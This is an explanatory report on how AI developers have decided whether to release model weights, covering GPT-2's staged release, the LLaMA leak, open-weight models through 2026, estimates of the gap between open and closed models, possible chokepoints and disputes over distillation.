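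To encourage caution, the Partnership then drew up questions for researchers to ask themselves, such as why they might regret publishing a result a year later. Salesforce used the questions and consulted the Partnership before releasing CTRL. Its paper used the consultation as part of the justification for publishing, presenting it as a way to bring values from across society into the decision. According to Shevlane, Salesforce had consulted only the Partnership's staff, who neither recommended release nor saw the full answers. The staff signed confidentiality agreements, and after reading a draft they asked Salesforce to make clear that the Partnership's member organisations had not taken part.

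The Partnership on AI eventually issued six recommendations, addressed to individual researchers, the leaders of research organisations, and conferences and journals. It thought the responsible choice in most cases was to publish as openly as possible. For difficult cases, it suggested internal reviews and a pool of outside experts who would advise under confidentiality agreements. It also thought computer security's system of private warnings would be hard to copy in practice, because it is unclear whom to warn about realistic fake video.

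The Partnership acknowledged the familiar problems of defectors and of companies using safety as an excuse for secrecy. It also pointed out that a conference might reject a paper because its authors had withheld their data, and that talented young researchers might prefer an employer that let them publish everything. Its recommendations were voluntary, so they could not remove these incentives.

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, had more power over its authors. In 2020 it required them to include a statement about the good and bad effects their work could have on society. The following year it replaced the statement with a less demanding checklist, on which authors reported, among many other things, whether they had discussed possible harms.

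Shevlane considers conferences a weak base for controlling risk. Authors have a reason to avoid controversial subjects in such statements, and the uses of research may be far removed from the paper. A conference can reject a paper but, like a journal, cannot stop a preprint. The requirement also asked people to describe risks, a much smaller demand than withholding a model.

Developers used staged release again, with mixed results. OpenAI applied it in 2021 to CLIP, which matches pictures with descriptions, and learned that people were using it to guide image generators, which the company had not seen as a major use. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days, as Solaiman recounts. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a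 neutral board choose who received early access. Researchers could then publish unflattering findings without fearing that the developer would deny them access, and outsiders would no longer depend on a company's choice of partners, as they had with GPT-2.

### Did GPT-2 make later warnings less credible?

OpenAI described its staged release of GPT-2 as an uncertain experiment. The press, as The Gradient noted at the time, reported that AI research was becoming "too dangerous to release", words OpenAI had not used in its announcement. The stronger claim persisted, and people arguing online about AI companies still cite GPT-2 as an early example of hype, especially now that the model looks so weak. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the cost of training a model of its class at around $20.

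This shows that some people remember the warning as a false alarm, but not that they trusted OpenAI beforehand. Many researchers dismissed the danger in the first days, before there was any outcome to judge, and might have dismissed later warnings anyway. Nobody in this debate seems to have measured whether trust fell.

Companies did not become less cautious in the short run. Google and Microsoft withheld their text generators in early 2020, a few months after OpenAI reported finding no strong evidence that GPT-2 had been misused. They may have been concerned about their reputations or their products.

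Clark, who had moved to the AI company Anthropic, reconsidered the decision in 2024. He compared it to a financial bet, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. He wrote in *GPT2 five years on* that he had come to prefer a few policy measures that would be useful in many possible futures to a confident bet on one particular danger. He also worried that risk-based proposals tend to give regulators powers that governments are slow to give up. Clark had helped lead the experiment, so his doubts are better evidence of a loss of confidence than jokes from people who had never believed in it.

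## How did near-frontier open-weight models become common?

Connor Leahy, the student who decided not to publish his copy of GPT-2, helped found EleutherAI in July 2020. It began as an online group of volunteers who wanted to reproduce GPT-3, which OpenAI offered only through its service. Leahy now argued that safety researchers needed large models they could study freely. EleutherAI published a model with 2.7 billion parameters in March 2021, GPT-J with 6 billion that June, and GPT-NeoX with 20 billion in February 2022. Google supplied computing time for the first two, as it had for copies of GPT-2. The group never matched GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, but anyone could download its models without explaining why.

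Richer companies later released much better models, some just as freely and some with conditions. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) separates permissive licences from custom ones. Permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, let people use, change, sell and redistribute a model as long as they keep the licence notice. Custom licences may forbid some uses or require large businesses to negotiate a separate agreement. Many of these conditions have never come before a court.

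Many of the largest models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each piece of text. They need less computation than models of the same size that use all their parameters, but the computer still has to store all the weights. The table gives the number of parameters in use at one time in brackets.

| Weights released | Model and developer | Parameters | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
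| June 2021 | GPT-J, EleutherAI | 6 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| May 2022 | OPT, Meta | 175 billion | Research only; largest version on request |
| February 2023 | LLaMA, Meta | 65 billion | Research only; on request |
| July 2023 | Llama 2, Meta | 70 billion | Free for businesses with up to 700 million monthly users |
| September 2023 | Mistral 7B, Mistral | 7 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| December 2023 | Mixtral, Mistral | 47 billion (13 billion) | Apache 2.0 |
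| July 2024 | Llama 3.1, Meta | 405 billion | Same user limit as Llama 2 |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek | 671 billion (37 billion) | DeepSeek's own licence; business use allowed |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek | 671 billion (37 billion) | MIT |
| April 2025 | Qwen3, Alibaba | 235 billion (22 billion) | Apache 2.0 |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI | 117 billion (5 billion) | Apache 2.0 |
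| June 2026 | GLM-5.2, Z.ai | 753 billion (40 billion) | MIT |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | Separate agreement for hosting businesses above $20 million |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open, Meta | 816 billion (42 billion) | Separate agreement for hosting businesses above $20 million |

### The LLaMA leak

Meta meant OPT to match GPT-3. Anyone could download most of the smaller versions, but researchers had to apply for the largest. Meta also published its engineers' logbook of the training run. In July 2022 BigScience, an international collaboration of researchers, released BLOOM, which had 176 billion parameters and was open to everyone. BLOOM had as many parameters as GPT-3 but was not near the frontier, because GPT-3 was two years old by then and OpenAI had better models.

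Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023. It had trained the model on an unusually large amount of text for a model of its size, all from public sources. The version with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on most of Meta's tests with less than a tenth as many parameters, and could run on a single graphics processor. Meta shared the weights only for research and decided case by case which applicants from universities, governments, civil society and industry would get them.

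About a week later, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a torrent of the files, which let people copy them from one another's computers. Meta got some websites to take copies down but could not stop the torrent, and Meta kept approving researchers. The arrangement had depended on everyone who received the weights keeping them private. For the same reason, Philip Campbell of *Nature* had doubted that universities could keep the full bird flu papers confidential. Far more people wanted LLaMA than had wanted the papers, and Meta had received more than 100,000 requests for it by July.

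People quickly built on the model. In March the programmer Georgi Gerganov wrote software that could run the smaller versions on a laptop. The same month, Stanford researchers trained the smallest version on 52,000 examples they had generated with an OpenAI model. The result, Alpaca, cost less than $600 to make and followed instructions about as well as the OpenAI model in a small comparison. The researchers soon took down their public demonstration, but they had published the examples and the training code, so anyone with the leaked weights could repeat the work.

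### Models for business

Meta could have kept its new model, Llama 2, private despite the leak, but released it in July 2023 for commercial as well as research use. The release included a version trained to hold conversations and refuse harmful requests. Llama 2 was useful to businesses but well behind the frontier. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies chips and AI, compared models on four tests from the period and rescaled the results so that the best score on each was 100. Llama 2 averaged 39.9, compared with 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

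Mistral, a Paris start-up founded in 2023, did not require users to apply for access to its models. It released its first model that September by posting a link to a torrent, the method that the LLaMA leaker had used in March. In December it released Mixtral, which made mixture-of-experts models popular among open developers. Mistral reported that Mixtral equalled GPT-3.5 on most tests. By SemiAnalysis's measure, however, open models did not close the gap with GPT-3.5 until Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024.

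The largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, was the first open-weight model with a good claim to be near the frontier. Meta trained it on more than 16,000 of NVIDIA's best chips. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that it matched a score a public closed model had first reached 71 days earlier. Meta also changed its licence to let people use Llama's outputs to improve other models, which the Llama 2 licence had forbidden, so developers could now distil a near-frontier model with its owner's permission.

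### Qwen, DeepSeek and gpt-oss

Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, released its first Qwen model in August 2023. By April 2025 the Qwen3 family ranged from 0.6 billion parameters, small enough for a phone, to 235 billion, which let researchers and small companies choose a size they could afford to adapt. Alibaba did not release the weights of every model, however. The research group Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, and Qwen 3.6 Plus, from spring 2026, as available only through a hosted service.

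DeepSeek, another Chinese company, released V3 at the end of December 2024. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run cost about $5.6 million at rental prices, not counting earlier research and experiments. SemiAnalysis scored V3 at 94.1 on its tests, close to the 95.5 for GPT-4o, which OpenAI had launched in May 2024.

The next month DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had introduced this approach to the public with o1 but hid most of the model's reasoning. Users could read all of R1's reasoning, and the MIT licence let them train other models on it. DeepSeek also released six smaller models, based on Qwen and Llama, that it had trained on R1's outputs.

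Falling computing requirements made it easier for such companies to keep up. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. K2.5 took little more than a quarter as many operations but scores 148 on Epoch's general index, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 took about 11 times as many operations as K2.5, though it labels its GPT-5 estimate speculative.

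Interconnects AI, a newsletter about open models, called the growth in releases during 2025 a "Cambrian Explosion". On 5 August, OpenAI released two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. They were notable mainly because OpenAI had made them. The larger one scores 141 on Epoch AI's index, below a Qwen3 model from the previous month that scores 146, though their uncertainty ranges overlap. Two days after gpt-oss, OpenAI released GPT-5, which scores 150, and kept its weights private.

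### The models of 2026

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models, judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). A month later Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. The investor Tomasz Tunguz gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as GLM-5.2. Demand was so high that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions after three days, Krywko reported in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026). Moonshot released the weights at the end of July, so other companies could run the model.

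In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 but withheld its weights for about two weeks of security testing. The company made the model by training GLM-5.2 further, without changing its design. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it tied with Kimi K3 at 60 points on the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's composite of nine tests. Claude Opus 5 scored 63. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) shows that by 1 September the top four models on that index were closed and the next four were open or due to be.

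Licences have not become steadily looser. GLM-5.2 came with the MIT licence, but GLM-5.3's licence requires a security review above a $10 billion threshold. Moonshot requires companies that sell access to Kimi K3 to make a separate agreement once they pass $20 million. Lambert notes that developers have rarely managed to enforce requirements to display a model's name in products built on it. Openness about training data has hardly improved. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none provided the information about it that the official definition of open source requires.

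Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters. Raschka ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro as the best open-weight model overall and Ergo as the best American one.

### Where Meta and Mistral stand

Meta did more than any other company to make open weights normal, then stopped releasing its best models. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark through a hosted service and did not release the weights. It partly reversed that decision on 15 October by publishing the weights of a later version, Muse Spark 1.2, as Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the model had extra safety training and met the company's internal thresholds for release. Two Apple desktop computers, each with 512 gigabytes of memory, can hold the model.

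*Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta still keeps its more advanced model, Muse Wonder, to itself. Meta held the title of best American open-weight developer for less than seven weeks, until Amazon released Ergo.

Mistral has moved towards openness. In February 2024, it offered its first Large model only as a service. Mistral Large 4 has a trillion parameters and uses 49 billion at a time. Mistral offered a hosted preview of it on 6 October 2026, then released the weights on 29 October after three more weeks of training. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that the company calls it the best open model built in the West.

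Mistral's published results support a narrower claim. Large 4 leads the open models on FrontierCode 2.0, a test of whether a software project would accept a model's changes, but it scores only 19.7%, against 19.3% for a smaller DeepSeek model. Two Chinese open models score higher than Large 4 on an index of defensive cybersecurity skills. In blind comparisons of code written by Large 4 and Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model, people preferred Claude's code 78% of the time.

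### How far behind are open models?

People often call the best open models "frontier-class", meaning that they are near the public frontier, the best models that ordinary customers can use. Laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released to the public. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. When CAISI tested how well models could turn known software flaws into working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, the publicly available GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%, and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. CAISI turned off the closed models' external safeguards to measure their full ability.

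Estimates of the gap therefore usually measure the distance to the best public models. For general ability, most recent ones fall between three and eight months:

- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.
- CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, about eight months behind. It later found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, a closed model released six months earlier.
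- Mozilla calculated a gap of 4.4 months from the length of task that models can complete.
- Raschka found that on 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, or about three months. Ergo was 177 days behind.

Estimates of the gap in cybersecurity tend to be longer. The UK AI Security Institute found a gap of 4 to 7 months in July 2026, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. Lyptus Research put the gap at 5.7 months, according to The Decoder. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported in October that GLM-5.3, the leading open model on Epoch's cybersecurity index, had reached the level the closed frontier was at six to seven months earlier.

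### A worked example

The results for GLM-5.2 show how much these figures depend on the test and the comparison. For each test, the table gives the time between GLM-5.2's release on 16 June 2026 and the earlier release of the closed model it most resembled.

| Test | Most similar closed model | Release of closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard coding tests, reported by Z.ai | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 16 April 2026 or later | 2 months or less |
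| Short cybersecurity tasks, UK AI Security Institute | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 4.3 months |
| Cybersecurity tests, CAISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 4.3 months |
| All subjects, CAISI | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 6.1 months |
| Simulated attack on a company network, UK AI Security Institute | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 6.7 months |

The testers broadly agree about what GLM-5.2 can do in cybersecurity. On the UK institute's short tasks, which each test a particular skill, the model did about as well as Opus 4.6 at every level of difficulty. The simulated network attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 progressed much like Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. The institute could not tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. It gives this result less weight because it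 has fewer such simulations than short tasks.

The disagreement about coding is sharper. GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on a private test CAISI wrote, in which models rewrite programs in a different programming language. On coding alone, the model was at most two months behind by Z.ai's figure and more than four by CAISI's. Z.ai was advertising a product, and its figure comes from well-known public tests that developers can prepare for. CAISI's test is a more convincing measure of performance on unfamiliar work, but it covers only one kind of programming.

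### Why the estimates differ

The same pattern appears across many models. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found that open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. The gap may be smaller on public tests because their questions can get into training data and developers can tune models for tests that customers watch. But the private tests may also measure different skills, so the comparison does not prove that open developers have trained on the answers.

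Easy tests completely hide the gap between models. GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% on one of CAISI's mathematics tests, slightly more than Mythos Preview, because both could answer nearly every question. Combining several tests into one score hides differences in specific skills. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 tied on the Intelligence Index, but Z.ai scored them at 32.2% and 54.4%, respectively, on the test of building software attacks.

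Cybersecurity benchmarks can test different skills. GLM-5.3 outscored every other model in Z.ai's run of CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and confirm flaws. On the index Mistral cites, which also requires models to repair the flaws, it scored 36%, well below several other open models.

The measured lag also depends on the starting date. Raschka takes an open model's score and finds the first public closed model to reach or exceed it. For R1, he counts 130 days from the preview of OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. Counting from the full version of o1, released that December, would give 46 days.

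Another way to measure the lag is to start with a closed model and count the time until an open one matches it. Raschka's 71 days for Llama 3.1 are counted from the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. By SemiAnalysis's scores, however, open models did not match GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 that December, more than seven months after GPT-4o's launch. The two used different tests, but the methods would differ even on the same test. Under Raschka's method, an open model that scores just above the old record counts as having reached the next closed model's level, however far ahead that closed model is.

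Gaps also grow in the time between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights. Twenty-nine days later it was 93 days behind, although neither it nor the closed model it matched had changed. A gap estimated on release day will therefore be shorter than one averaged over several months.

A gap in months also depends on how quickly the frontier is moving. Mozilla used measurements of the longest task a model completes half the time, where a task's length is the time a person would need to do it. For closed models, this length doubled every 5.5 months. A gap of 4.4 months therefore means closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). If the length doubled every three months instead, the same difference in ability would be a gap of only 2.4 months.

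Testers also have to decide how much computing each model may use. When Lyptus gave GPT-5.3 Codex five times its usual allowance of text, the longest cybersecurity task it could handle rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. The UK AI Security Institute gave open and closed models equal allowances, but a full network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model. Someone with a fixed budget could therefore run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one run of Opus. Repeated attempts might narrow the practical gap between open and closed models, except where the open model cannot do a necessary step at all.

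### Are open models catching up?

The evidence on whether open models are catching up is mixed. The UK institute's gap narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026, while Epoch's general average grew by a month. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest when R1 appeared in January 2025. Raschka's figures for individual models at release show no steady trend: 71 days for Llama 3.1, 130 for R1, 95 for Kimi K3, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Ergo.

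Closed models made some of their largest advances in cybersecurity in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The UK institute cautioned that its estimate could not show whether open models would make the same jump. By late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues thought that one open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, had made it (*GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Z.ai's own results also showed a large advance. GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on the test of building software attacks, though well below Anthropic's newer Mythos 5.

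Forecasting from such charts is risky. In *Prediction*, Dborin used Artificial Analysis scores to measure how long open models took to catch up, and predicted that a frontier open model would appear on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka found that the best open model was 93 days behind the frontier.

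## Were there points at which release could have been stopped?

Keeping open-weight models further behind the frontier would have required points at which someone could stop a release. Biology had several, most of them early in the research. Cryptography had one, which worked on companies but not on hobbyists. In AI, the developer alone has usually decided whether to release a model's weights.

| | Pathogen research | Cryptography | AI models |
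|---|---|---|---|
| Who could say no? | Funders and institutions before the work; journals after it | Export officials, but in practice only to companies | The developer |
| What does replication require? | Virus samples, specialist skill and a high-containment laboratory | A published method, a programmer and an ordinary computer | Chips, data and engineers to train an equivalent; only a download to copy released weights |
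| How many could do it? | Few laboratories | A few dozen researchers around 1980; far more programmers by the 1990s | Many research groups for GPT-2; roughly a dozen companies near the frontier in 2026 |
| Is the danger easy to recognise? | Often, from the purpose of the experiment | Yes for a product with long keys, no for a research proposal | Seldom, because one model has many uses |
| Can anyone undo a release? | A laboratory can destroy a virus, but nobody can recall a published method | No | No |

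### Who could refuse

An experiment like Fouchier's needs money, virus samples and a high-containment laboratory, which is built and equipped to keep dangerous microbes inside. Before a dangerous result exists, a funder can turn down the proposal, and the institution that runs the laboratory can forbid the work. Journals can act only after the result exists. The NSABB also became involved at that stage, and it could advise on the H5N1 papers but not block them.

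Journals have seldom used their chance to stop release. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* lists disputes over the 1918 flu virus, two kinds of bird flu and the synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox. In each case, the editors and advisers eventually favoured publication. Most life science journals have no written policy for assessing the risks of publishing such research.

*Biosecurity in an age of open science* (Smith and Sandbrink, 2022) reports that the biology and medicine preprint servers bioRxiv and medRxiv also screen papers for danger before posting them. MedRxiv had turned away work on pathogens that might cause a pandemic, but made an exception for the Covid-19 virus because other scientists needed the results quickly. These defences have large gaps. According to an index Smith and Sandbrink cite, only 1% of countries had appropriate oversight of dual-use research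 on especially dangerous pathogens.

In cryptography, officials could refuse AT&T an export licence, but nobody was in a position to keep PGP off the internet.

AI papers often appear first on arXiv, a preprint server whose moderators check mainly that a submission is on topic and resembles research. Developers upload weights to hosting sites such as Hugging Face, which does not test what a model can do before letting people download it. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on Hugging Face on 27 July 2026 as a free 1.56-terabyte download, according to TechNews' *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營* (2026). A download that size fits on one ordinary hard drive.

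Copies that people have already downloaded are hard even to trace. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party compared Chinese models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress had paid $5 billion to remove. Officials could locate that equipment, such as radios on towers, but a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into products whose buyers never learn where it came from.

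### Why one release is enough

A funder may prevent an experiment altogether by refusing to pay for it, but a developer can withhold only its own model. If other developers can build an equivalent, the public gets the capability as soon as one of them publishes the weights.

Suppose five developers could each train the same dangerous model, and each independently has a 10% chance of releasing it. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one releases it is about 41%. For N developers who each independently have a probability p of releasing the model, the chance of at least one release is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

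| Capable developers | If each has a 2% chance of releasing | If each has a 10% chance of releasing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 5 | 10% | 41% |
| 12 | 22% | 72% |
| 50 | 64% | 99.5% |

With 12 developers, keeping the chance of any release below 10% would require each developer to be more than 99% likely to hold back. Developers also face the decision again with every generation of models. If five developers each have a 10% chance of releasing a model in each generation, the chance of at least one release over three generations is 79%.

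Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that a harmful action can go ahead even if nobody is selfish. In their model, every agent wants to act only if the action would do good overall, but each makes a random error in judging its value, and the most optimistic agent decides for everybody. In their example, a harmful action has a true value of −1 and the agents' errors have a standard deviation of 1. A single agent then has about a 16% chance of mistaking the action for a good one. With four agents, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%.

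One example is nuclear weapons research, a field with far stricter secrecy than AI. Since 1946, American law had made all information about nuclear weapons secret until officials released it. Until the late 1970s, perhaps only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then pieced the mechanism together and published it because they thought secrecy was keeping the public out of nuclear policy.

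AI developers often stand to gain from a release, which makes one more likely than in a model that assumes well-meaning agents. But developers also influence one another. Several companies withheld their equivalents of GPT-2 because OpenAI had done so. If all 12 developers in the example always made the same choice, the chance of a release would be 10%, compared with 72% if they chose independently. That is a good argument for trying to build a norm of restraint. However, imitation can also spread openness. The Grover team published its largest model once it could point to similar ones online.

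Bostrom and colleagues advise each agent to demand a larger expected benefit when more agents could act. In one version of their model, a lone agent should act on any positive estimate, but each of two agents should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if its estimate is above 1. This works if the others follow the same rule, but a developer that ignores it can have the market for open models to itself. Giving many people a veto causes the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic person decides and may block something valuable.

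### Why dangerous models are hard to recognise

Withholding only the dangerous models requires knowing which ones they are. Shevlane calls this the identification problem, in which a laboratory has to find an ability that is both risky and not already widely available. Reviewers of Fouchier's experiment could assess its specific purpose. A plan to train a general language model gives reviewers much less to assess, because the same model may tutor students, write advertisements, and repair or attack software.

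AI usually advances in small steps, partly because of how scientists earn credit. A DeepMind researcher told Shevlane that a paper's first and last authors get most of the recognition, so few people want to spend years on a large joint project. Researchers publish many modest improvements instead. Someone at the Partnership on AI admitted to having no good answer for which improvement researchers should hold back.

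Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested the model's practical knowledge of dangerous biology. It scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). But DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, which anyone could already download, did about as well, so withholding gpt-oss-120b would have kept little from the public. If every developer reasons this way, no single release will seem worth stopping.

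The same paper concludes that existing tests do not yet give a developer enough confidence to justify holding a model back. The tests may also be becoming less adequate, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the abilities models need for AI research were getting harder to measure.

A shared measure of AI capability might help. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first phase of training. They would not cross a limit until they could better understand and monitor AI. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and pointed out that pretraining loss does not depend on the second phase, reinforcement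 learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in how much they would help an attacker.

Sudden jumps in AI capability are easier to notice than gradual progress. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that Anthropic made more than eight months of progress in two months with Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company then restricted. But Anthropic had already trained the model by then, whereas a funder has to judge an experiment from the proposal, before it is run.

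### Is the cost of training a chokepoint?

Frontier models are so expensive that only a few organisations can make them. On this view, AI has a better chokepoint than biology did, because governments can watch a handful of companies and control the supply of advanced chips.

Students with free computing time could replicate GPT-2, but not a system that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. In the worked example, reducing the number of capable developers from 50 to five cuts the chance of a release from 99.5% to 41%.

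But the cost of training only determines who can build a model. Meta paid to train Llama 3.1 and then gave away the weights, so others could use it without paying for the training. Higher training costs have not noticeably lengthened the wait for a similar open model either. Shevlane estimates that people who wanted to misuse the full GPT-2 had to wait about four to seven months to download something similar. The best open-weight models now trail the public frontier by about three to eight months. These periods are not strictly comparable, because one concerns a single model and the other a whole field, but they are similar even though a frontier model now costs much more to train.

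#### Chip export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China. Z.ai faces tighter restrictions because the Commerce Department has put it on the Entity List, and companies on that list generally cannot get goods under American export controls without a licence. Z.ai still produced GLM-5.3, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, called the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity so far.

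Moonshot has not said which chips it used for the main training of Kimi K3, or how many. *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an analysis from Tencent's technology news service (腾讯科技), infers that the company had thousands of chips comparable to NVIDIA's Hopper generation but no large clusters of the newer GB200. Its engineers compensated with better methods, which Moonshot says made training about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's. Moonshot has published those methods, so its competitors can use them too. Within days of K3's launch, Alibaba previewed a model with 2.4 trillion parameters.

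Export controls may still have slowed Chinese developers, and without them open models might already have caught up. A shortage of chips also limits how many customers a company can serve, as Moonshot found after launching K3. But export controls were never meant to prevent publication, and they don't stop Amazon, Meta or Mistral from releasing weights.

#### Falling costs and leaks

Any barrier based on computing power gets lower as chips become more plentiful. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Better methods also reduce the computation needed to match an existing model. The LessWrong post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests that this amount might fall by a factor of 60 each year. A commenter objected that some of the matched models, such as Grok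 3, had used an unusually large amount of computation for their ability, which makes the followers look more efficient than they are. Catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini would probably be harder.

Training frontier models may take less computation than outsiders had assumed. Kaplan wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That limit is still about 17 times Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5. Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

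The figure matters because many proposals to slow AI through international agreements depend on monitoring the largest computing clusters. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong user worried that smaller clusters, which nobody monitors, might soon be enough to train a dangerous model. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's statement covered most of its models, so the most powerful ones could have exceeded the figure.

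Once a model has been trained, someone can steal or leak its weights without paying to train it. The chance of a leak rises with the number of people who have copies. If 1,000 people receive the weights and each independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is about 63%. Meta restricted access to LLaMA, but the weights leaked about a week after its release.

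### Distillation

A developer can distill a rival's model using only its answers to a large number of questions, without access to its weights. The developer still needs a capable model to start with, but distillation saves much of the work of producing good training examples. This weakens structured access, because any customer who can query a model can also collect training data from it.

On 22 July 2026, soon after Kimi K3 appeared, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, as Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot,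 Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai.

The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process and generate, from American models since at least late 2024. They say the companies broke the American developers' terms of use, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is central to the companies' strategy. They also consider DeepSeek's published cost for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data.

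Moonshot denies copying. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with corporate customers, attributed K3's performance to the company's own design. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes another employee, Randy Xian, who joked that Moonshot must have trained K3 in 15 days, since Fable 5 became public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. It also quotes outside experts who called the accusation political and pointed out that a model's output is not copyrighted.

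Beijing rejected the agencies' claims the day after they appeared. The foreign ministry attributed Chinese AI to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

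Xian's joke is a good argument against the claim that Moonshot built K3 entirely from Fable's answers, but a weaker one against the claim that Moonshot used some of them late in training, which can take much less time. Anthropic had also launched Fable 5 on 9 June, so the interval would be about five weeks.

The agencies' dates are also puzzling. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek had released those two models by January 2025, and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August. Later updates to R1 and V3 might explain part of the discrepancy. The agencies' list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets people use and adapt freely.

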